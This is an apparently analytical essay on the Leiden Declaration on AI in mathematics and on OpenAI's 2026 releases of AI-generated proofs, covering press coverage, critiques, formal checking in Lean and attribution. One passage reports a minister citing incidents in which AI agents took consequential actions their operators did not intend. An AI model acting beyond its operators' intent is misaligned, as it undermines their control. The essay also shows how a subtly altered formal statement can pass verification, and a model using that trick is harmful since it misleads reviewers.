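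Sixteen of them then formed a working group, with the Eindhoven mathematician Jim Portegies as convenor. They consulted widely and took eight months to produce the 11-page declaration. Ochigame told Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that he had probably never seen so much debate over such a short text.

Harris wrote in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, that the group's members had "extremely varied" relations to AI (*The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, 2026). People who disagree about AI can still agree on what they value in mathematics, and Portegies told Cursor that he had looked for as much common ground as possible. This may be why the Declaration contains no forecast of what AI will be able to do.

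OpenAI announced its result 13 days before the Declaration came out. The Declaration doesn't mention the unit distance proof, although the group says the text reflects the technology as of May 2026 and may have had time to add it. But the press release quotes Ochigame, one of the Declaration's authors, as saying that results "such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture" raise worries about closed access, poor attribution and secrecy about methods. Reporters who connected the Declaration with OpenAI were therefore following Ochigame's comments.

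### How the press made it a rebuke

The figure of 150 mathematicians and the emphasis on hype both appear in a report by the news agency AFP, which The Star published as *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. AFP wrote that the Declaration warned governments "especially" not to believe the hype about AI's "maths abilities". Both quoted details are misleading, because the recommendations to policymakers are the shortest of the four sets and the one on hype is about the capabilities of the industry's products in general.

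Tangermann went further in *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI*, an article for the technology site Futurism. It opens with an amateur who said he had solved an Erdős problem with ChatGPT, moves on to OpenAI's claim about the unit distance conjecture, and then presents the Declaration as "perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet". He wrote that the signatories were warning governments about AI's ability to solve complex mathematical problems. But the working group never denied that AI could solve them, and much of the Declaration is about how that ability could affect mathematics.

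In the Declaration, the working group advised mathematical organizations to use publishing agreements to prevent anyone from using authors' material as training data without consent. Another headline, in The Next Web, presented the Declaration as an order to companies: "The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration telling AI companies to stop using ...".

Other coverage was closer to the text than Futurism's, which presented the Declaration as a denunciation. Ars Technica's *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* reported that the Declaration came two weeks after OpenAI's announcement but had taken eight months to draft. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* lists, among other headlines, a *Nature* editorial that endorsed the Declaration and recommended that other fields develop similar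 rules.

### What the Declaration asks for

The working group names five values and five threats, which roughly correspond:

| What the group wants to preserve | What it thinks endangers this |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why a statement is true | AI produces plausible arguments that are wrong, and formal proofs may not match what people think they state |
| Results have authors, who take credit and responsibility | Models often reuse people's ideas without citing them |
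| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Success comes to depend on access to AI that companies control |
| Experts judge work by its depth, difficulty and significance | Companies publicize results before experts can evaluate them |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions and gain understanding from them | Questions get priority because AI can handle them |

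Only the first threat is mainly about AI making mistakes. Several of the others would get worse as AI improved, because people's careers would depend more on access to it as it became more useful.

Eleven of the recommendations are for individual mathematicians. The group asks them to disclose the tools they use, take responsibility for errors, credit people rather than machines, and help journalists put results in context. It also asks them to consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would be enough, even if that delays a result, and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary.

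The Leiden Declaration makes eight recommendations to mathematical organizations and charitable funders. They should, for example, set standards for AI-generated proofs, which might require a human description of the central argument. They should also support research laboratories that do not depend on industry money and provide legal help to mathematicians who negotiate with companies.

The group asked less of companies, because mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. It asked that collaborations between mathematicians and industry at least meet academic standards and let people speak openly about company policies.

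The Leiden Declaration makes four recommendations to policymakers. Three are to strengthen legal protections for authors, regulate the AI industry and invest in public computing. The fourth is "Don't believe the hype". Here the declaration states that the technology industry currently has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do, and asks policymakers to consult "experts, including mathematicians" rather than rely on "press releases or popular reporting of mathematical results".

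The full recommendation contains no example of an overstated claim and no estimate of how overstated such claims are. It covers journalism as well as corporate publicity, so an official who learned of the Declaration from a headline and concluded that AI was bad at mathematics would be ignoring its advice.

The statement about incentives is sound. Harris told AFP that the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment. AFP added that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, and Anthropic had both moved towards stock market listings in the preceding days. These incentives don't prove that any particular claim is exaggerated, but exaggeration is a real risk, as shown by Kevin Weil's false announcement about ten Erdős problems in October 2025.

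### Who supported it

The headline figure of 150 signatories was out of date within days. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reported more than 130 at publication, and AFP counted over 150 on the same day. Cursor soon reported over 1,500. By 11 June there were more than 2,100, according to Harris, and by late July more than 3,000. Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* listed 4,445 names in late November.

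The counts differ mainly because people kept signing. They include people who aren't professors, contrary to what AFP's report suggested, and some who aren't mathematicians. The November list includes many doctoral students, some researchers from other fields and a self-described junior developer. The endorsements are better evidence of expert backing than the total number of signatures.

The most important endorsement came from the International Mathematical Union. Its vice-president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that AI "opens new and exciting opportunities" but also raises questions that mathematicians must examine. The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society also endorsed the Declaration. Kevin Buzzard and Jeremy Avigad, who both work on computer-checked proof, praised it in the press release, so its supporters included mathematicians who use computers in their research.

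Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, called the Declaration "wonderful" and said he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. Terence Tao also endorsed it, although OpenAI had published a video the week before in which he praised the potential of its products for research. Harris welcomed Tao's endorsement but told AFP that it was "not healthy" to keep turning to one person as the voice of mathematics. Scholze and Tao could support the same text because it leaves open how useful AI is.

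### Why Gowers did not sign

Timothy Gowers went to the Leiden workshop but did not sign the Declaration. He was glad it existed and agreed with most of it. But in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, published on 26 July, he objected to the Declaration's "confident assertions and recommendations" about matters on which he was unsure.

One of these was authorship. The working group wants credit and responsibility to stay with people, and Gowers asked what that would mean for the unit distance problem. Nobody had credited a human with the solution, and he thought nobody should, although people had explained the proof very well and had developed the mathematics the model relied on.

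Gowers then imagined an AI that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there, checks its solutions formally and explains them in as much detail as anyone wants. Such a system would leave no human author to take credit or responsibility. Gowers would be sad to lose the pleasure of solving problems, but he found it hard to argue that mathematicians should therefore preserve the ownership of theorems, and he pointed out that most stars have no name.

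Gowers's main worry was the loss of mathematical culture. If a pandemic killed every mathematician but left all the books and papers, other people would need decades to revive the subject, because much of what mathematicians know is in their heads. He feared AI could slowly do the same damage by removing the motivation to spend years becoming an expert. He suggested giving most of the credit for an AI-generated proof to the person who digests and explains it, rather than the person who typed the prompt.

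Gowers also considered each of the five threats. He thought unreliable proofs were less of a problem than they had been in September 2025, since the best models made fewer things up and software had become better at translating proofs into Lean. He had just used one such system, Aristotle, to formalize a complicated paper without needing to know any Lean. He doubted that companies could use their money to make mathematicians care about uninteresting problems. In his experience, mathematicians point out what a model can't do, and the companies then feel challenged to do it.

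Overhyping seemed less serious to him than some other threats because there was "no shortage of people publicly (and rightly) pointing that out". The record partly supports him, since Thomas Bloom quickly corrected Weil's claim and Gary Marcus questioned the unit distance announcement within a day. But critics also made mistakes, including Cal Newport's account of how people found the counterexample and Marcus's October complaint about the failure rate. Officials who cannot follow the mathematics cannot easily tell good corrections from bad ones, and would do better to ask several experts directly, as the Declaration recommends.

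### Was it obsolete on arrival?

A reader of Harris's newsletter objected that the working group had not understood how much formal checking would change mathematics once AI could do it. The reader called the Declaration "basically obsolete already today", then softened the remark but still argued that a blog post should be sufficient if a proof comes with enough evidence, such as a formal check. Mathematicians, in the reader's view, should be discussing what counts as evidence instead of where to publish. Harris replied on Silicon Reckoner that the Declaration's authors disagreed about this, and that he did not think "transformative" was the right word for formal checking.

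The Leiden Declaration encourages authors to supply formal proofs where feasible, and warns that a formal proof may not correspond to what people think it proves. That warning was justified, since Buzzard found errors of this kind in an early formalization of the unit distance proof. But formal checking is a minor part of the Declaration, and the reader was right that it would soon matter more. Within four weeks OpenAI had a complete Lean proof of the unit distance result, and it supplied complete Lean proofs for many of its October results.

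These developments weaken the group's concern about correctness, but not its concern about understanding. The group's first value combines the two, because human readers usually learned something from a proof that convinced them. But when Lean users confirmed that November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, nobody could explain why the theorem was true.

David Bachman, a professor of mathematics and computer science, anticipated this case in June. In a piece also titled *The Leiden Declaration*, he asked what mathematicians should do if the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis were 10 billion lines long, so that a machine could check it but no human could read it in a lifetime. He complained that the Declaration did not address such questions. The proof in this case is 17 million lines of code, far fewer than in his example but still too many to read. There may be a much shorter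 proof that nobody has found.

The Declaration contains part of an answer. A mathematical society that followed its advice might require a human description of the central argument, and the Riemann proof would not yet qualify. But Bachman wanted to know whether mathematicians should reject such a theorem or build on it in later research, and the Declaration offers no guidance on that.

More broadly, Bachman complained that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He argued that asking mathematicians to accept slower results for the sake of the discipline's norms puts those norms ahead of new knowledge, and that cultures that try to stay unchanged through a technological upheaval usually fail. He would rather see new ways to recognize people's contributions and evaluate machine-generated proofs. He also thought it odd that the Leiden Declaration lists AI's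 dangers to society but none of its broader benefits.

That criticism is only partly fair. The group did ask organizations to write new policies, and it didn't ask anyone to give up AI. But in many of its recommendations, it assumed that people write most papers and that journals have time to review them. Gowers made a similar point about the recommendation on authors' rights, which seemed to him to belong to a world in which mathematicians spread their results mainly through journals.

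Kirwin Hampshire, another mathematician, thought the Declaration too mild. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes his late July essay, in which he called it "a well-muffled scream". Colleagues had told him that people could still judge and enjoy proofs, or write their own for fun, after AI became better at finding them. Hampshire considered this false comfort. He found creating new mathematics a spiritual experience, and compared its future to being an author in a library that already holds every possible masterpiece. No rule about disclosure or authorship could address that concern, but he objected more to the Declaration's tone than to its recommendations.

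### Doubting the company and doubting the capability

"Don't believe the hype" can mean either that a company's announcement is poor evidence of what its AI can do or that the AI can't do what the company says. The two sentences under that heading support only the first meaning, but AFP and Futurism conveyed something closer to the second.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is a major advance, and that the company would publish an excited announcement in 90% of the cases where it is one and 60% of the cases where it isn't. After reading the announcement, the official should raise the estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Someone who assumed that companies never exaggerate would raise it to 100%.

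An official who read the headline as a judgment of the capability would put the probability that it is real below 50%. That would make sense only if companies were more likely to publish such announcements about weak models than about strong ones. An incentive to exaggerate makes an announcement weaker evidence for the capability, but doesn't make it evidence against it.

The official can then consult independent experts. If they would praise the model in 80% of the cases where it is a major advance and 10% of the cases where it isn't, their praise multiplies the odds by eight, from 1.5 to 12, and raises the estimate to 92%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the advice has two parts. An official who only distrusts press releases still doesn't know much, and can learn more from the experts recommended in the second part.

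The headline meaning also conflicts with the next recommendation, to regulate the industry. The working group based its case for regulation on military use, surveillance, misinformation and environmental harm. Most of these dangers are greater if AI works well, so an official who decided the technology was mostly hype would have less reason to regulate it.

### From June to December

An official who dismissed AI's mathematical ability in June would have been badly wrong, because by December AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. People helped with at least the Riemann proof.

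An official who consulted mathematicians in June would have done better. Gowers and Daniel Litt had already written that the model solved the unit distance problem without human help. Portegies told Cursor that AI was very good at applying ideas from one area of mathematics to another, but had much more trouble developing new theories and was even more limited outside mathematics. He said it was an exaggeration to suggest that a model that can solve mathematical problems can solve everything. This was a reasonable description of the evidence at the time, and the later test results in biology support his doubts that success in mathematics carries over to other fields.

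But experts could be too cautious about the future. After OpenAI released its ten results in August, The Decoder reported that the remaining Millennium Prize Problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans. It quoted the mathematician Trefor Bazett, who said AI was "not close" to replacing human researchers. The same article mentioned that Noam Brown of OpenAI thought more computing power might be enough to solve the Millennium problems. OpenAI solved one of them within weeks, so Brown was closer to right on this question, even though he had an incentive to overstate what his company's models could do.

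Brown's advantage was presumably inside knowledge. He could see how the models improved as OpenAI spent more on computing, while outside mathematicians mostly saw results the company chose to publish. Officials who want good forecasts therefore need independent experts with access to the companies' data, which is more than the Declaration asks for in its two sentences.

Outside experts changed their minds quickly. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medallists, including Scholze and Tao, who had both endorsed the Leiden Declaration, published a declaration of their own, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the statement came a week after AI had solved one of the field's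 biggest open problems.

The medallists complained that companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving problems had always been a means to understanding, and that a flood of statements marked true or false could destroy that understanding. Tao regretted that the medallists had not consulted as widely as the Leiden group, but they had written their text in about a week because they considered the matter urgent.

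The medallists' declaration had over 7,000 signatures a week later, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would "not age well" because ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. He and the medallists agreed that AI was successful but disagreed about what its success meant for mathematics.

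Five days after the medallists, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. In their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* they expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and said that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported that almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day.

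The Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) wrote in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that people often ask whether talk of danger is "just hype from the AI companies". He answered that mathematicians could see the speed of progress for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

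An official who kept following the Declaration's advice would have heard by mid-September that the mathematical abilities were real and that some leading mathematicians were alarmed. The official would also have had reason to question the alarm. Green infers AI's danger to humanity from its progress in mathematics, and the Leiden group had warned companies' audiences against treating mathematical tasks as a measure of general ability. That warning applies to claims that AI is dangerous as well as to claims that it is impressive. Still, a government can reasonably take precautions on weaker evidence than it would need before buying a product.

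By the end of November, few mathematicians still asked whether the achievements were real. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) listed the unit distance conjecture, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis as prominent examples of how mathematics had changed that year. They wanted to avoid both "uncritical enthusiasm" and "defensive alarm", and thought the open question was what kind of mathematics people should build with AI.

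An official who simply believed OpenAI in May would also have been right about the direction of mathematics, the field where outsiders could most easily check the company's claims. But the same trust in announcements would have led the official to believe Weil's false claim in October 2025, and to expect much larger gains in biology and medicine than OpenAI's own tests showed in September.

### What governments did

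No government appears to have replied to the Declaration itself. The closest thing to a response is *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to the British parliament on 7 September by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. Narayan said that the abilities of the most advanced models "continue to advance rapidly". As evidence, he cited a finding by the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most of the latest models were well above that trend.

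Narayan relied on public testing rather than a company's account of a theorem, which is consistent with the Declaration's advice, although the experts were AI evaluators, who were better placed than mathematicians to answer a question about security. He also described several incidents in which AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of these themselves. If he had ignored everything companies publish, he would have missed that information, and companies have less commercial reason to exaggerate such incidents than their successes.

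Mathematicians also looked for ways to advise governments more regularly. In October, 32 of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies, with mathematicians guiding the work. It lists AI safety as one of the aims. The Leiden group had been warier of industry and wanted public laboratories with their own funding. Partnerships could give mathematicians the inside knowledge they lacked in August, but advisers who depend on a company for access may find it harder to contradict it in public.

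The signatories of the September letter had asked the Royal Society to declare an emergency. The Society responded with a conference, and in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Luckhurst (2026) doubted that this was what they had in mind. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports that Green and his Oxford colleague Jon Keating convened the conference, which filled a lecture hall and drew over 750 online viewers. Green told the audience that mathematics might have a golden age ahead, but that much of what mathematicians valued was under threat.

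## Should results be announced before they are reviewed?

Mathematicians usually learn of a new theorem from a preprint, which the author posts online before any journal has accepted it. A journal then sends the paper to referees, experts who look for errors and judge whether the result is new and important. This process, called peer review, can take years for a long paper. OpenAI announced the unit distance result to the public before peer review had begun.

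The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* objects to announcing results before they are reviewed. It says that companies seek publicity "on market timelines" through press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper or other information needed to evaluate the result, and that news reports then overstate what the software did and understate the human work behind it. It asks mathematical organizations to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to treat press releases and blog posts only as a supplement.

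The argument also assumes, though the group didn't say so, that people keep believing the first account they hear. Early publicity would do little harm if corrections reached everyone who had seen the announcement. The October release suggests that corrections reach far fewer people. OpenAI's post about it on X, which Marcus reproduced the next day, had 15.2 million views within about a day. OpenAI listed the corrections in a file in its online repository, which few of the people who saw the post can have opened.

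The harm from missing a correction depends on how much the correction changes. People who missed the correction to Kevin Weil's claim about ten Erdős problems believe in an achievement that never happened, whereas people who never hear that OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts still have a roughly accurate picture of the release.

### Was the May result marketing?

Newport suspected that the May experiment "might be more about marketing the power of their new model" than about advancing computer-aided mathematics. A commenter on Marcus's post, who identified himself as a mathematician, explained why mathematics would suit that purpose. He wrote that nobody outside the field needs pure mathematics, but everyone thinks it takes enormous intelligence, and in some areas the results are easy to verify.

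Melissa Lee argued in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that research-level mathematics makes it easier for investors to believe a company is close to artificial general intelligence, which could raise its share price. OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public and reportedly hoped for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion.

OpenAI used the May result to promote its products. One of its pages shows Noga Alon's praise for the proof together with an offer of free ChatGPT Pro access for academic researchers. But the same experiment can serve both marketing and mathematics. Newport may well be right to suspect OpenAI's motives for publicizing the result, but those motives are not evidence about whether the proof deserved Alon's praise.

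A company's motive matters more when outsiders cannot check its claim. If OpenAI had published a false proof of a famous result, experts would probably have exposed it within days, as Bloom exposed Weil's claim. The company therefore had a commercial reason to get the proof right, and it had the proof checked. It risks much less when it describes something only its own staff can see, such as how often the model fails. For such claims, the incentive to overstate is a good reason to ask for evidence, and to suspend judgement if none is given.

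Because of this incentive, a company's silence about a fact can also be evidence of overstatement, if the company could easily disclose the fact and would want to if it were flattering. Suppose a company would publish a flattering success rate 90% of the time and an embarrassing one 10% of the time. Silence is then nine times as likely if the rate is embarrassing. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now see a 90% chance that the rate is embarrassing.

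Silence about training is much weaker evidence, because a company would hide its methods from competitors whether or not they were impressive. So of the omissions Marcus listed in May, the number of failed attempts was the most suspicious and the training method the least. Even the missing number of failures is only mild evidence, since OpenAI may not have thought to count. In October OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had tried, even though the figure implied that the model failed on more than 90% of them, but a group of mathematicians had publicly asked for it by then.

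### What OpenAI disclosed

The Leiden group's description of results announced without a research paper doesn't fit the May announcement, which came with the full proof and the paper by nine outside mathematicians. Other things that critics and advisers asked for were missing, and the October release had a different set of gaps:

| Information or check | Unit distance result, May | October release |
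|---|---|---|
| Paper with the full argument | Yes | Yes, for each result |
| Explanation by outside experts | Yes, on the same day | Mostly left until later |
| Complete Lean proof | Five weeks later | For about 42% of manuscripts |
| Prompts | Yes | For ten results |
| The model's working | Abridged | Summaries for ten results |
| Name of the model | No | No |
| How OpenAI trained it | Only that the training was not specific to mathematics | No |
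| Number of problems tried | No | Yes |
| Cost of computing | No | An average |

The details missing in May do not affect the theorem. But without the model's name, nobody could tell whether a product OpenAI later sold was the model that had found the proof.

The proof had a kind of review before the public heard of it, because nine experts checked and rewrote the argument for the companion paper. A journal would normally ask fewer people. But a journal's editor chooses referees independently of the author, whereas OpenAI chose whom to approach. There is no known public account of whether the company paid the nine or asked them to keep anything confidential. Their paper includes Bloom's remark about how little we learn from the result and Melanie Matchett Wood's warning about false proofs, so they evidently felt free to write things OpenAI would not have used to promote its work.

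Formal peer review would not have prevented most of what critics disliked in May. Referees would have read the proof, which was sound, but not the blog post, which contained the claims about biology and medicine. The post went wrong by drawing large conclusions about the model from a result that mathematicians had reviewed only as mathematics.

### The advisory group

OpenAI changed its procedure after the Fields Medallists' declaration of 11 September. It approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, introduced the group on 21 September. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose nine members include Gowers and Wood, both of whom worked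 on the companion paper, and Ulrike Tillmann of the International Mathematical Union.

This time the terms were public. AGMAI states that its members take no payment, will publish their recommendations, and have no power over any company's decisions. Martin Hairer, one of the nine members, wrote the next day to counter what he called "a torrent of misinformation". Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, added that nobody from OpenAI takes part in the group's conversations and that, apart from confidentiality requirements, members have signed nothing that limits their public statements. Those requirements do limit members, who may know things about unreleased results that would help others judge the company, but they are hard to avoid if a company is to show anyone its results in advance.

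The group's first task was urgent. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, also dated 21 September, that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not say which. Anyone working on such a problem, including doctoral students writing theses, now had to wonder whether OpenAI already had a solution.

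AGMAI asked mathematicians what the company should do and received over 600 replies. Eight days later, it published its advice in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Since companies were running such tests anyway, it then explained how they should release the results.

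The advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof. If a mathematician does, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody does, the company should search the literature for related ideas, rewrite the proof in a readable style, and put it in a repository that no AI company controls. It should have the proof formalized as far as possible and disclose the model, prompts, running time and estimated cost for each result. It should also fund efforts to understand the proofs, through existing nonprofit institutions that decide for themselves how to spend the money.

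The group wanted companies to release significant results "as soon as possible" and did not ask them to wait for referees. This advice was closer to OpenAI's practice than to the slow pace of a journal. The group also asked companies not to use the releases as marketing.

### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI published its October manuscripts less than six weeks after it began training the model. It said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, and it did follow parts of it, including the request for the number of problems attempted. But it put the manuscripts in its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and said it was still looking into alternatives hosted by mathematicians. It promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases. It also said it was "important to continue to evaluate" its internal models on mathematics, which amounts to refusing AGMAI's first request.

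*Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, concludes that OpenAI fell short of the standards, above all on human understanding. AGMAI gave no verdict and left mathematicians at large to judge how well OpenAI had followed the recommendations. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the advisers described publication as "the beginning, not the completion".

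Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) recounts that The Verge spoke to more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". Some of the papers were almost unreadable. Lee reports that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

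Within two days, OpenAI had removed three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others, together about 2.4% of the manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider this many repairs normal for mathematics at the frontier. The rate is low for unrefereed work, but it includes only errors found within a few days, when nobody could have read more than a small part of the release.

Errors can also spread between papers that are released together. The 62-page paper on equations with solutions in fractions relies on two other results from the same release, and Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that neither had been confirmed. If each of three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, a theorem that needed all three would have an 86% chance. A mathematician who builds on a recent preprint can normally ask its author about a doubtful step, but these papers were written by a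 model that outsiders could not use.

Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, objected to how OpenAI released the results. According to a reader's comment under Marcus's October post, she considered "math by press release" unhealthy for the field and wanted OpenAI to use normal scientific processes instead of putting hundreds of results on GitHub. The quotation is second-hand, but the objection matches the Declaration's recommendation on peer-reviewed publication.

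Marcus wrote that OpenAI's description of its procedure "would never pass peer review", but that depends on the journal. A mathematics journal judges the proof and doesn't require authors to explain how they thought of it. A computer science journal would reject a paper about a new model that didn't explain how the model worked. OpenAI had published a lot of mathematics and very little computer science, so the criticism is fair if the release is meant as evidence about AI, but mostly irrelevant if it is meant as a set of theorems.

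### The case for speed

Journals could not have reviewed the October manuscripts in any reasonable time. Peer review relies on volunteers, who can take years to check a single long paper. Lean checks a proof far faster once it has been translated into code, and AI systems now do most of the translation. In November, Kakaes reported that this "autoformalization" was changing mathematics. OpenAI's model found its proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and the company had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October, long before a journal would have received its first referee's report.

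Lean also rejects any proof that depends on an error, even a sign error that a referee could miss deep in a long paper. If a theorem has a complete Lean proof, waiting for referees before announcing that it is true would gain very little.

Delaying an announcement also causes problems. While a company keeps a solution to itself, other people go on working on the problem, and the company can advertise results that nobody can examine, as OpenAI did on 21 September. Secrecy would also worsen the complaints about unequal access. Mathematicians themselves don't wait for referees before they read and cite each other's preprints. But a company that issues a press release is addressing millions of people who can't judge the result, unlike the colleagues for whom preprints are mainly written.

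These replies are weaker for manuscripts without Lean proofs. As of October, OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, according to Signal Desk. Readers of the other 58% had neither a referee's review nor a computer check to rely on. OpenAI could have released the formalized results first and held the others back for a few weeks, but mathematicians working on those problems would have learned of the solutions later. AGMAI preferred that companies publish without a Lean proof if formalization would cause an unacceptable delay, as long as they stated clearly what a computer had checked.

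### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. A small change can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. In the unit distance result, the same δ > 0 has to work for arbitrarily large n. If the code instead said that for arbitrarily large n there is a δ > 0 for which some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, δ could depend on n, and an ordinary square grid would be enough to prove it. A grid of nine points has 12 unit distances, which is about 9^1.13, and a grid of a million points has nearly two million, or about n^1.05. Lean would accept a proof of this altered statement, but the proof wouldn't refute Erdős's conjecture, because the exponents shrink towards 1 as the grid grows.

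A person can often rule this out quickly. The formal statement of the theorem on the zeta function takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function already in Lean's shared library, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for trickery. They also reported that someone else had replicated the check. But they wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release as a whole matched the original problems. AGMAI had asked companies to supply a separate file containing only the statement, so that a program can verify that the proof proves exactly that statement. An expert still has to read the statement, but it is a few lines long instead of thousands.

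Lean doesn't check whether a result is new either. If GPT-5's ten Erdős solutions in October 2025 had come with Lean proofs, the code would have passed, even though other people had already published the solutions. Lean also doesn't detect missing citations. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some mathematicians complained within days about missing citations in OpenAI's August results.

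Judging significance is even harder to automate. Lean checks a textbook exercise and a famous conjecture in the same way, and only people who know a field can say which of 372 solved problems will affect other work. Referees and editors make that judgment during peer review, so a faster check of correctness replaces only part of their work. The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October reached a similar view. Harvard CMSA recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, that subject experts guide the formal libraries, and that mathematicians create new publication formats for databases, interactive work and exposition. It warns that changing how departments evaluate research may temporarily add to the burden on their staff.

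### "Raw research data"

OpenAI responded to the October criticism partly by pledging $5 million to a mathematics foundation, as Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported on 16 October. Giving the money to a foundation fits AGMAI's advice that AI companies should not direct the work of understanding their results. If all of it went to the October release, each of the 372 problems would get about $13,000. That might pay for a workshop on a few of the most important results, but not for experts to spend months on each.

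The company changed its procedure again when it announced its results on local smoothing, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and quantum chromodynamics on 26 October. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still had to turn into scientific understanding. It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to study each result. The experts had recommended a different release strategy for each one.

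This partly restored the practice of May, when outside mathematicians explained the proof on the day it was announced. It also described the model's output more modestly, although the same statement introduces the manuscripts as "three new discoveries". Both descriptions can be right, because "raw data" is a good description of a manuscript that nobody yet understands, even if it is a poor one of a finished proof. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof, so its truth was not in doubt, but researchers still had to work out which other results had depended on the hypothesis and what to put in their place.

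The criticism continued after the statement. On 5 November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) complained that the company's "lack of transparency" was still causing problems two months after its initial advances. The charge is too broad if it covers the mathematics, because by then OpenAI had published hundreds of full arguments and many Lean proofs. It is accurate about the model, because outsiders still did not know how OpenAI had trained it and had not seen the prompts for most of the October results.

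Further disclosure by OpenAI would help, but Tao has also been working on a way to depend less on such disclosure. A nonprofit he founded has developed Open Math OS, a platform that gives mathematicians open-source AI models, cloud computing and collaboration tools. According to UCLA's *Mathematicians develop their own AI tools amid concerns over commercial models*, the researchers building such alternatives are worried about how companies handle mathematical discoveries and research data. If a model on such a platform proved a theorem, others could rerun it with the same prompt, count how often it failed and read everything it wrote along the way.

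## Whose earlier work do the announcements leave out?

Rerunning a model on an open platform would not reveal which papers its ideas came from. Mathematicians raised this problem in May and again in August, when one of them accused OpenAI of research misconduct. Critics tend to run three faults together:

- A missing citation is a failure to name earlier work that contains an idea the paper uses. An author can commit it innocently, by not knowing the work.
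- An overclaim of novelty is a statement that a result or method is newer than it is. A press release can make one even if the paper behind it has a perfect list of references.
- Plagiarism is taking someone's idea and presenting it as one's own. Two people who think of the same thing independently are not plagiarists.

Anyone can show that a citation is missing by comparing a paper with the literature. Plagiarism is harder to prove, because the accuser has to show where the idea came from. US federal rules treat plagiarism as research misconduct only if it was intentional, knowing or reckless.

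### Why language models lose track of sources

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model. The model can learn a technique this way without keeping a record of which paper it came from. Text about a famous theorem usually names its discoverer, so the model learns both, but a useful step in the middle of a specialist paper has no name attached to it.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists poor attribution as one of five threats. It asks mathematicians who use models to make a "proactive effort" to find the sources, and to say so in the paper if they can't find them.

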